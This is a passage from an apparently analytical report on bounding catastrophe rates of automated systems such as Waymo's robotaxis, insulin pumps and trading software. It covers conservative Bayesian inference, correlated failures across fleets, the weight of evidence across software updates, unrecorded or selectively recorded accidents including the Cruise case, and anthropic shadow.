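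The argument also assumes that a second period tests the system as thoroughly as the first. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what happens when an assessor doubts this for a nuclear protection system. If the assessor sees no chance that the system is fault-free, then in the worst case a long run of successes can eventually reduce confidence in it, because so many successes begin to suggest that the tests are all repeating each other. Further successes never reduce confidence if the assessor gives some probability to the system being fault-free, although they may raise it only to a ceiling below 100%.

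### How much of the work the prior does

An obvious objection to these methods is that the conclusion comes from the prior and the record adds nothing. This is true for some claims, and the calculation can show which ones.

The table gives the minimum confidence in two claims about Waymo given its record so far, by conservative Bayesian inference (own calculations). The claims use rates from other industries. The first is that a single car causes a catastrophe less than once in 10 million driving hours, and the record is 18.1 million hours without one. The second is that a fault across the whole fleet causes a catastrophe less than once in 5,000 fleet-years, and the record is 3.4 fleet-years without one. Both calculations assume that the developers aimed for a rate ten times lower and that the assessor had some confidence, before seeing the record, that they reached it.

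| Belief before the record | Single-car claim, after the record | Fleet-wide claim, after the record |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 10.01% |
| 50% | 84% | 50.02% |
| 90% | 98% | 90.01% |

The record can raise an assessor's confidence in the single-car claim from about 79% to 95%. It adds almost nothing to confidence in the fleet-wide claim, so an assessor who wants to end up 95% confident in that claim has to start at practically 95%. Anyone who is confident that Waymo's fleet won't fail all at once should therefore have reasons other than its clean record.

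An analysis without a prior still requires judgment, because people must decide what the record contains. In *Reply to "On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method for Reactor Core Melt Frequency"* (1979), Apostolakis and Mosleh describe two bodies that studied the same experience with emergency reactor shutdowns. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted one failure in 7,908 trials. One of the Electric Power Research Institute's readings was no failures in 114,332 tests. The 95% upper bounds from these counts, calculated without a prior, differ by a factor of about 23 (own calculation).

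Apostolakis and Mosleh's main reply to the objection is that stating a prior exposes the judgment to criticism. In their own case, Easterling could find the missing 0.88 of a core melt, and they could admit the mistake, because they had published their numbers. A panel that had simply declared the risk acceptable would have been much harder to correct.

This reply is persuasive in an open scientific dispute but less so in a license application, where the applicant wants a particular answer and can choose a prior that produces it. It seems sensible for a regulator to ask for the calculation in reverse, with the applicant stating how much prior belief the claim requires and then giving evidence to support that much belief. That evidence must be separate from the operating record. If an expert is 90% confident in driverless cars largely because they have had no catastrophes so far, updating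 that 90% on the same record counts the record twice.

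## Correcting for shared software and updates

A fleet of 1,000 driverless cars provides 1,000 separate trials of some faults but only one trial of others. If the software misjudges cyclists in low sunlight, each car is a separate trial because it meets different cyclists at different times. Sharing a program makes the record more useful here, because each car's driving is evidence about all the others. A catastrophe from such a fault starts with a single car, so vehicle-years are the right measure of exposure.

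An expired security certificate, a corrupted map or a faulty update affects every car in a fleet at about the same time. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which several units fail together for one reason. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The relevant exposure was the number of updates CrowdStrike had sent out, not the computers' huge combined running time. Exposure to failures like this is best measured in fleet-years, or sometimes in updates.

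Both kinds of failure fit in one formula. If a fleet of *N* cars runs for *t* years, single cars cause catastrophes at a rate *r* per vehicle-year, and common causes produce them at a rate *h* per fleet-year, then:

P(no events) = exp(−(*Nr* + *h*)*t*)

The table shows the power of one clean year if *r* is one in 10,000 vehicle-years and *h* is one in ten fleet-years (own calculations).

| Cars in the fleet | Power against the single-car rate | Power against the fleet-wide rate |
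|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 9.5% |

Adding cars does not change the last column. Some failures affect many cars but not the whole fleet. For example, a power cut could darken the traffic lights in one city and confuse every car there. For these failures, exposure should be counted in years of operation per city.

### Effective sample size

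Survey statisticians have a formula for partly dependent data, because people in the same household tend to give similar answers. Suppose there are *n* trials in groups of *m*, and the outcomes of any two trials in a group have correlation *c* (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always match). The *effective sample size*, meaning the number of independent trials that would give the same precision, is:

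*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*c*)

The denominator comes from adding up variances. If each trial has variance *v*, the total for a group of *m* independent trials has variance *mv*. Correlation adds *cv* for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*c*.

For 1,000 copies of one program with a correlation of 0.01, the formula gives 1,000/10.99, or about 91.

| Correlation | Effective size of 1,000 copies | Effective size of 10,000 copies |
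|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 909 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effective size never exceeds 1/*c*, however many copies there are. Adding separate fleets increases it much more than adding copies to one fleet. Five companies that each run 1,000 copies of their own program have an effective sample of about 455, compared with about 98 for one company with 5,000 copies.

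Dividing 3 by the effective sample size gives only a rough upper bound, though, because the formula for effective sample size describes the precision of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single common cause decides the outcome for all 1,000 copies, and otherwise each copy succeeds or fails independently. The correlation is then 0.01 and the effective sample size is 91, which would give an upper bound of about 3.3%. The correct 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 0.32%, barely above the 0.30% for independent copies.

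If the chance of a common cause is 10% instead, the bound jumps to 50%, and the effective sample size makes the record look better than it is (own calculations). This happens once that chance passes 5%, because a clean record is then too common to rule out a high failure probability. A record without failures also can't show what the correlation is, but an operator could learn something about it by checking whether minor faults occur in many cars within the same hour.

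### When tests only look independent

Salako and Zhao's *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) also uses conservative Bayesian inference. It examines what an assessor can conclude when the assessor believes that tests are independent but isn't certain.

Their model has two unknowns, the probability *x* that a test fails and the probability *λ* that a failure is followed by another. If *λ* equals *x*, the tests are independent and the chance of *n* clean tests is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. If *λ* is 1, every test has the same outcome as the first, so the chance of a clean record is 1 − *x* however many tests are run. A system with a failure probability slightly above 1 in 10,000 would then have a chance of just under 0.9999 of passing any number of tests.

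Salako and Zhao set the required limit at one in 10,000, which they give as the target for the hardwired backup at the Sizewell B nuclear plant. (The plant's software-based system had an easier target of one in 1,000, not one in 10,000 as stated above.) Their three imaginary assessors begin 60%, 63% and 83% confident that the system meets the limit, and each allows a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated. For all three, worst-case confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero, as already described for nuclear protection software.

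The next table shows a similar case. The assessor is 75% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 100,000, and wants to show that it is below one in 10,000. The last column replaces one in 100,000 with zero, so the assessor is 75% confident that the system has no faults (own calculations).

| Clean tests | Certain of independence | 5% doubt | 5% doubt, possibly fault-free |
|---|---|---|---|
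| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 300,000 | Over 99.9% | 43% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | 94% |

Even a good system that fails once in 100,000 tests should have failed about ten times in a million independent tests. The third column falls because, after a million clean tests, the better explanation is that something made failures impossible to see. Salako and Zhao suggest that the tests may have been too easy, or that whoever checked the results missed the failures.

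A few failures can therefore help demonstrate reliability. In a driverless-car example, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* sets a limit of one fatal event per 100 million miles. If isolated failures occur among many failure-free miles, confidence that the car meets this limit can grow towards certainty, because the failures rule out the possibility that every mile has the same outcome. Each failure still adds a lot to the mileage required, and consecutive failures add more.

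This calculation is deliberately pessimistic, and few assessors would believe in perfect correlation. Waymo's 183 injury crashes didn't all happen together, which is good evidence that ordinary driving errors aren't perfectly correlated. But the crashes are poor evidence about common causes, because those may never have shown up in an ordinary crash.

### Counting hazardous deployments

Fleet-years and deployments measure different things, and a two-level model shows how they combine. Suppose that a share *q* of all deployments is hazardous, and each hazardous deployment causes catastrophes at a rate *h* per fleet-year. The others never cause one. A deployment that has run for *t* years has a clean record either because it is safe, with probability 1 − *q*, or because it is hazardous and has been lucky, with probability *q* × exp(−*ht*). The chance that every deployment has a clean record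 is the product, over all of them, of:

1 − *q* + *q* × exp(−*ht*)

If there are *n* deployments of equal length, setting this product to 5% gives the upper bound on *q*:

*q* = (1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)) / (1 − exp(−*ht*))

For 20 deployments of five years each, the numerator is 0.139. If *h* is very large, the denominator is 1 and the bound is 14%. If *h* is 0.1, the denominator is 0.393 and the bound is 35%. If *h* is 0.01, the denominator is 0.049 and the formula gives 285%, so there is no bound. At that rate, even if all 20 deployments were hazardous, they would have a 37% chance of completing their combined 100 fleet-years without a catastrophe.

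| Clean record | Bound on *q* if *h* is very large | If *h* is 0.1 | If *h* is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 deployments, 5 years each | 14% | 35% | None |
| 20 deployments, 10 years each | 14% | 22% | None |
| 40 deployments, 5 years each | 7% | 18% | None |
| 20 deployments, 50 years each | 14% | 14% | 35% |
| Whole inventory (31 deployments, about 250 fleet-years) | 9% | 17% | None |
| Learned systems (12 deployments, about 59 fleet-years) | 22% | 57% | None |

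If hazards appear quickly, adding deployments lowers the bound, but running existing ones for longer does not. If they appear slowly, the bound depends mainly on the total number of fleet-years, not on how many deployments those years come from. At a rate of 0.01, any bound at all requires about 300 clean fleet-years, which is more than the whole inventory has.

An advocate who quotes the 9% figure is therefore assuming that any hazardous system would already have been discovered. This is reasonable for a fault that makes a system misread an ordinary red light, but not for faults that need a rare combination of events, which are the most likely to survive testing.

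The model also treats deployments as independent, which is doubtful for the 25 trading firms because their programs share inputs. Counting the firms as one deployment leaves seven in total and raises the bound for quick hazards from 9% to 35% (own calculation).

Every update is partly a new deployment, since it may introduce a new hazard. Suppose an operator has released 50 updates in five years without a catastrophe, and each version ran for about five weeks. If a harmful update would cause a catastrophe almost at once, the upper bound on the share of harmful updates is 5.8%. If it would take a year on average, the bound rises to 61%, because the next update would usually replace the harmful version first (own calculations). When updates are frequent, a clean record is therefore much weaker evidence about delayed failures than about immediate ones.

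### "Proven in use" arguments

Engineers call the use of past operation as evidence of safety a "proven in use" argument. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, explain that IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, accepts such evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. If Waymo changed its software monthly, a strict reading of this rule would leave it with about 17 million miles of evidence at its mid-2026 pace. The upper bound on its catastrophe rate would then be about 18 per 100 million miles, 16 times the bound from the full record.

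Salako and colleagues think this rule wastes evidence. A small change can ruin a reliable system, but this is rare, so the old record is only somewhat less relevant. Other regulators are less strict. Transport authorities may accept a new system that is "globally at least equivalent" to the old one, and the US Food and Drug Administration looks for "substantial equivalence" between medical devices. But as Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024) points out in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, guidelines that allow old evidence don't specify how much weight it should get.

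How much of the record can be carried over depends on what changed. Salako and colleagues describe several cases:

- **The new version adds an independent safety monitor.** If the monitor can only prevent failures, the new version fails only where the old one would have failed too. It is then at least as safe, whatever the old failure rate was.
- **The new version fixes a known fault and is otherwise identical.** It is probably safer, but fixes sometimes introduce new faults.
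- **A new program replaces the old one, written to the same specification by better methods.** Programs written this way are usually more reliable, but this one could be an unusually bad example, or the old one an unusually good one.

Even the monitor is less certain to improve safety for a fleet than for a single car, because it could wrongly stop every car on a freeway at the same moment and so become a common cause of failure itself.

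Retraining a neural network doesn't fit any of these cases well, because it can change the system's behavior in situations where nobody intended a change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires a reliability claim to be supported by tests of the same software version. It says that carrying over data from earlier versions is probably infeasible for machine-learned components, because nobody can explain well enough how they work. This is the strongest objection to treating Waymo's miles as one record, although extensive regression tests (repeating old test cases on the new version) would partly answer it.

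### How much an old record is worth

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much new evidence a given amount of old evidence is worth. In their example, a driverless car has operated in a city through the winter, and the assessor wants to know how reliable it will be in summer with the same software. The unit of evidence is the scenario, a short sequence of traffic events.

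The assessor wants to show that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer scenarios. For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving but only 9% of summer driving, which supports 90% confidence that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 failure-free winter ones raises the worst-case confidence in the claim from 84.4% to 89.9%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, or about one summer scenario for every eight winter ones.

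These confidence figures look too high. A prior that satisfies all the stated beliefs gives 82.7% and 84.7%, so the worst-case figures can't be higher than that (own calculation). The exchange rate is still roughly right, since by the same calculation the winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones.

The recalculated confidence doesn't keep rising with a longer winter record either. It peaks at about 86% after some 2,200 winter scenarios and then declines. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) had already found and explained this effect in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. The assessor's 90% is a belief about winter and summer in general. If the record shows that the car is almost perfect in winter, it must be almost perfect in summer too to match, and the worst-case prior puts the remaining 10% on the case where it falls short.

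They solve this by requiring a stronger belief, which they call *unconditional improvement*. The assessor must be, say, 90% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, *whatever the old version's failure rate turns out to be*. The added monitor and the repaired fault can justify this belief, but the replacement program can't. A longer clean record for the old version then always strengthens the case for the new one, up to a limit.

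Let *φ* be the confidence that the change did no harm, *p* the failure rate to rule out, *g* the lower rate that the developers aimed for, and *n* the clean miles since the change. For very small rates, an endless clean record before the change brings the worst-case confidence in the new version up to:

*φ* / (*φ* + (1 − *φ*) × exp(−(*p* − *g*)*n*))

Immediately after the update, *n* is zero and the expression equals *φ*. So under this method, an assessor who is 90% sure an update did no harm can be at most 90% confident in the updated system, even if the old version had driven a trillion clean miles.

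In the earlier example based on the human death rate, going from 90% to 95% confidence took 69 million clean miles, which is about 18 weeks of driving for Waymo's fleet at its mid-2026 pace. The old record is valuable, since starting from 50% would take about four times as many miles. But an operator that updates every month never reaches 69 million miles on any version, so it has to be at least 95% sure of each update in advance.

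Small doubts also add up over many updates. If ten updates each have a 99% chance of doing no harm, and those chances are independent, there is about a 90% chance that none of them does harm (own calculation).

*Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) finds that evidence from before a change helps most while experience with the new version is still short. For fleet-wide catastrophes, that experience is always short, so nearly all confidence in an update must come from testing and analysis before its release.

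### Pooling Waymo's versions

In most of its safety research, Waymo combines all of its driverless miles across software and hardware releases. It says that dividing the miles would reduce statistical power, that recent driving makes up most of the total anyway, and that researchers often group different versions of a technology. Studies of automatic emergency braking, for example, combine systems from several manufacturers.

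Splitting the record reduces its statistical power. The table divides the 271.3 million miles into equal parts and shows what we could infer about catastrophes from a clean record for one part (own calculations).

| Miles in one part | 95% upper bound, per 100 million miles | Power against a rate of 1 per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| All 271.3 million | 1.1 | 93% |
| A half | 2.2 | 74% |
| A fifth | 5.5 | 42% |
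| A tenth | 11 | 24% |
| A fiftieth | 55 | 5% |

For ordinary crashes, Waymo has less need to pool miles across periods and software releases. A tenth of its miles would contain about 18 injury crashes on average, compared with 102 expected from human drivers over the same distance, which is more than enough to show a difference. Waymo could already publish injury rates for individual periods or major releases, and it says that more mileage will make it possible to study shorter periods.

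Whether miles from different software versions can be pooled depends on the question. Waymo's research measures how its service has affected crash rates compared with human driving, and an average over all versions is suitable for that. Waymo assesses the safety of new releases separately, by evaluating each one before deployment. A regulator who uses the pooled miles to predict catastrophes is concerned with future releases, so the average is useful only if those releases resemble the old ones. For this reason, Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the periods between significant software updates.

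A dangerous version can also go unnoticed in a pooled record. Suppose one release drove 1% of Waymo's miles, or 2.7 million, and would cause a catastrophe every 10 million miles on average. There is a 76% chance that it would have caused none in those miles. At the mid-2026 pace, the whole fleet drives 2.7 million miles in about five days, so if the release stayed in use across the fleet, it would cause a catastrophe about every two and a half weeks on average (own calculations).

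Operators can limit this danger by releasing each update gradually, as *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposed for new systems. With 1,300 cars on the road, an update installed in 5% of them could make at most 65 crash together, so nearly every crash would have to seriously injure someone to pass the main threshold. Gradual release helps much less with a fault triggered by a particular date or a rare signal, because the whole fleet may be running the update by then.

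## Correcting for missing and selected records

All the bounds so far assume that if a catastrophe had happened, somebody would have recorded it and traced it to the right system. Let *d* be the probability of that. If the true rate is *r*, catastrophes enter the record at the lower rate *dr*, and the chance of a clean record over an exposure *T* is exp(−*drT*). Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of:

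3/(*dT*)

If half of all catastrophes would go unrecorded, *d* is 0.5 and the bound doubles. Waymo's would rise from 1.1 to 2.2 catastrophes per 100 million miles.

The formula assumes that each catastrophe has an independent chance of going unrecorded. Secrecy often violates this assumption, because an armed force that conceals one weapons accident will probably conceal the next one too. If there is a 10% chance that it would conceal all of them, the chance of a clean record is at least 10% however high the true rate is, so the record can't provide a 95% upper bound on that rate.

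### Which catastrophes would reach the record

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, sets strict crash-reporting rules for driverless cars in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). An operator has five days to report any crash on a public road in which someone is killed or taken to a hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, an airbag opens or a vehicle needs a tow. The five days start when the operator hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit. Late or untruthful reports can bring penalties of up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million. Unlike Waymo's own comparisons, the order also covers crashes that a driverless car contributed to without touching anything.

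A crash that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people would also bring police, ambulances and reporters, so *d* is very close to one here. Smaller events are less certain to be recorded. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* says that operators no longer have to confirm each month that they have nothing to report. An operator that files nothing may therefore have had no crashes or may have failed to report them.

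Tracing an accident to the software is harder than noticing the accident. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It didn't detect her underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, Cruise reported the crash the next day but left out the dragging, and didn't correct the omission in its ten-day report.

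NHTSA discovered the omission by watching a video it had requested. Cruise later added details to its reports on four other crashes and paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine. The federal record therefore included the crash almost immediately, but at first it omitted the part that the software caused.

Trading programs and weapons seem to have no comparable public register. A private trading firm may be able to lose hundreds of millions of dollars without telling the public, and outsiders who hear of the loss may not know whether a software fault or a bad bet caused it. A loss above $1 billion is harder to hide because lenders and trading partners usually find out.

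With weapons, the problem is establishing who or what caused a disaster. Nobody can hide the destruction of an airliner, but Iran denied for three days in January 2020 that it had shot one down, and an armed force can keep secret whether an air-defense battery was in automatic mode.

Slow harms may be the easiest to miss. Suppose that in an average year 5,000 of 100,000 insulin-pump users have a dangerous drop in blood sugar for ordinary reasons. Chance alone would typically move that total by about 70. A dosing fault that seriously injured another 100 people over the year might not stand out, even though it would pass the main threshold if counted as one event.

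The table applies the correction to the inventory's fleet-years. Every value of *d* is a guess and applies only to events above the main threshold.

| System | Fleet-years | *d* | Fleet-years × *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 5.8 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Insulin pumps | 9.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Auto GCAS | 19 | 0.9 | 17 |
| Automated trading | 210 | 0.5 | 105 |
| Google's data-center cooling | 7.9 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
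| **Total** | **253** | | **135** |

The upper bound rises from 0.012 to 0.022 catastrophes per fleet-year. Nearly all of the increase comes from trading. If only a tenth of catastrophic trading failures became public, the bound would be 0.059.

### Failure logs that leave out the type of failure

A log can include every failure without recording its type. In their August 2026 study, Salako and Muhammad examine how this affects conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the worst result consistent with a few stated beliefs. In their example, a driverless car's safety monitor either allows the main software's plan or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger.

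The assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor fails less than about once in 9 billion decisions, and wants to be 95% confident that its failure rate is below some limit. The missing detail makes no difference until the monitor fails. But suppose it fails once after about 900 billion failure-free decisions. The table shows roughly how many more failure-free decisions are needed to restore 95% confidence.

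| What the assessor knows | Further decisions needed |
|---|---|
| That a failure occurred, but not its type | 10 billion |
| The type, and that neither type can be rarer than some tiny rate | 10 trillion |
| The type, but only a minimum rate for both types together | No number is enough |

The last result arises because the assessor's beliefs allow that a good monitor might occasionally miss dangers but never raise a false alarm. If good monitors behave this way, a single false alarm proves that this monitor isn't good. An assessor whose log doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms can't draw this conclusion, and so regains confidence too easily despite using a worst-case method.

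Salako and Muhammad address this problem by calculating the result for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest. The reliability targets in the example are illustrative, and nobody has converted them into crashes per mile.

None of this changes the bounds for catastrophes while the count is zero, but it matters for smaller failures, which people use as warning signs. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car stopped and then moved again because its software had mistaken the collision for one from the side. A log that listed only "collision with pedestrian" would have left out this error.

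### Systems withdrawn after an accident

A count of the driverless services now operating will leave out Cruise. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023), and Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. According to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*, the company cited the time and money required and the growing competition, not the accident.

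Counting only survivors can make a dangerous class of systems look safe. Suppose 20 fleets each have a true rate of one catastrophe per ten fleet-years, and every operator shuts down after its first catastrophe. After five years, about 12 fleets should still be running, all without a catastrophe. Their 61 fleet-years give an upper bound of 0.049 per fleet-year, half the true rate. Including the other eight fleets adds about 18 fleet-years and eight catastrophes, which brings the best estimate to the true rate of 0.1 (own calculations).

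Cruise disclosed some of its mileage, announcing its first million driverless miles in *One Million Driverless Miles* (2023). GM Authority's *Cruise Traveled 2 Million Driverless Miles In California In 2023* (2024) puts the total at up to 5 million by late October 2023. State data account for only about 2 million of those miles, so the total is less reliable than Waymo's. The table uses 5 million and counts the October crash as Cruise's only serious-injury crash, although there may have been others.

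| | Waymo alone | Waymo and Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | 276.3 million |
| 95% upper bound on catastrophes, per 100 million miles | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| Serious-injury crashes | 3 | 4 |
| Serious-injury crashes per million miles | 0.011 | 0.014 |

Adding Cruise's record back slightly lowers the bound on catastrophes, because it adds miles but no catastrophe. It also raises the rate of serious-injury crashes by about 30%, although it adds less than 2% more driving. It adds almost no useful fleet-years, because only about 45 Cruise cars were driving at any moment in 2023 (assuming 15 mph), too few for a shared fault to be likely to injure more than 50 people.

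Cruise also estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in 5 million miles was between 5% and 39%. A fleet driving as much as Waymo did in mid-2026 would have two to 20 such collisions a year (own calculations).

An advocate could exclude Cruise from the class because nobody had shown that its cars outperformed skilled drivers, and may well be right to do so. Based on the 5 million figure, Cruise did worse than average human drivers in Waymo's areas if more than about 20 of the 50 police-reportable Cruise crashes that IIHS counted happened with nobody at the wheel (own calculation). But the same test must then apply to fleets with no known accidents.

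### Systems that passed a screening

The systems in the record needed permission to operate, which many candidates never get. The record therefore bounds the catastrophe rate only for systems approved on similar terms.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose regulators and the companies' own tests admit every safe system and stop a share *c* of the hazardous ones, meaning those that would cause a catastrophe in about as much service as the existing types have had. If *h* is the share of hazardous systems among all candidates, their share among the admitted ones is:

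*h*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *hc*)

The 31 deployments in the inventory gave an upper bound of 9.2% on the share of admitted systems that are hazardous. Solving the formula for *h* gives the corresponding bound for all candidates (own calculations).

| Share of hazardous systems that screening stops | Upper bound on the hazardous share of all candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 50% |
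| 99% | 91% |

The better the screening has worked, the less the clean record shows about what would happen without it. The record can't show how effective the screening was, because it contains no unscreened systems for comparison.

Restrictions continue after a system is admitted. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that by July 2026, months before California's freeway ban, Waymo had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving over the same construction-zone problem. Waymo's record therefore includes few miles in conditions the company had found dangerous.

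Zoox, which received the first federal exemption for a commercial robotaxi that month, faces similar limits. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) explains that NHTSA can issue operating authorizations that expand as the technology matures, and that Zoox still needs permission from the states. A clean record from Zoox would be good evidence for admitting other robotaxis in the same gradual way, but much weaker evidence for letting a company start with 10,000 cars.

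### Catastrophes that leave no observers

The extreme case of a missing record is a catastrophe that kills everyone who could have recorded it. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that people who estimate extinction risks from their own past will tend to underestimate them, because nobody can find an extinction in their own history.

Ćirković had already illustrated the effect with a toy model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). A model of this kind might have 100 planets like Earth. A catastrophe strikes 50 of them, and only five of those end up with observers, while all of the other 50 do. Only five of the 55 inhabited planets, or 9%, have the catastrophe in their past, so an estimate based on inhabited planets would put its probability 5.5 times too low. If the catastrophe never leaves observers, every inhabited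 planet has a clean record whatever the true rate is. In that case, *d* in the reporting formula is zero and there is no upper bound.

The main objection is that survival is still evidence of low risk. Suppose the chance of extinction per century is either 50% or 0.1%, and we initially consider these equally likely. Humanity's chance of surviving ten centuries would be about 0.1% at the higher rate and 99% at the lower one. It seems reasonable for the survivors to conclude that the lower rate is far more likely, even though they could not have observed their own extinction. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the supposed bias does not exist. Whether he is right depends partly on whether people should treat their own existence as evidence, which philosophers still dispute.

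Another objection is that the record includes more than human survival. Craters on the Moon preserve a history of impacts whether or not anyone survived on Earth. Bostrom himself, with the physicist Max Tegmark, used such evidence in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*. If natural events often destroyed whole planets, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before such an event had time to happen. Because Earth formed fairly late, they concluded that these events happen at most about once per billion years. This bound covers only events unrelated to human technology.

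The bias can also go the other way. The asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs may have been necessary for humans to evolve, and Ćirković's paper argues that only impacts within a narrow range of sizes would have had that result. Observers like us would then be *more* likely than average to find a large impact in their past.

Whoever is right, the argument has almost no effect on estimates of the risk of survivable catastrophes. In a world of more than 8 billion people, an event that killed 60 would reduce a given person's chance of being alive to record it by less than one in 100 million. An accident that killed a million would reduce that chance by about one in 8,000. A machine that could start a nuclear war by itself might be an exception, but no system in the inventory can do that.
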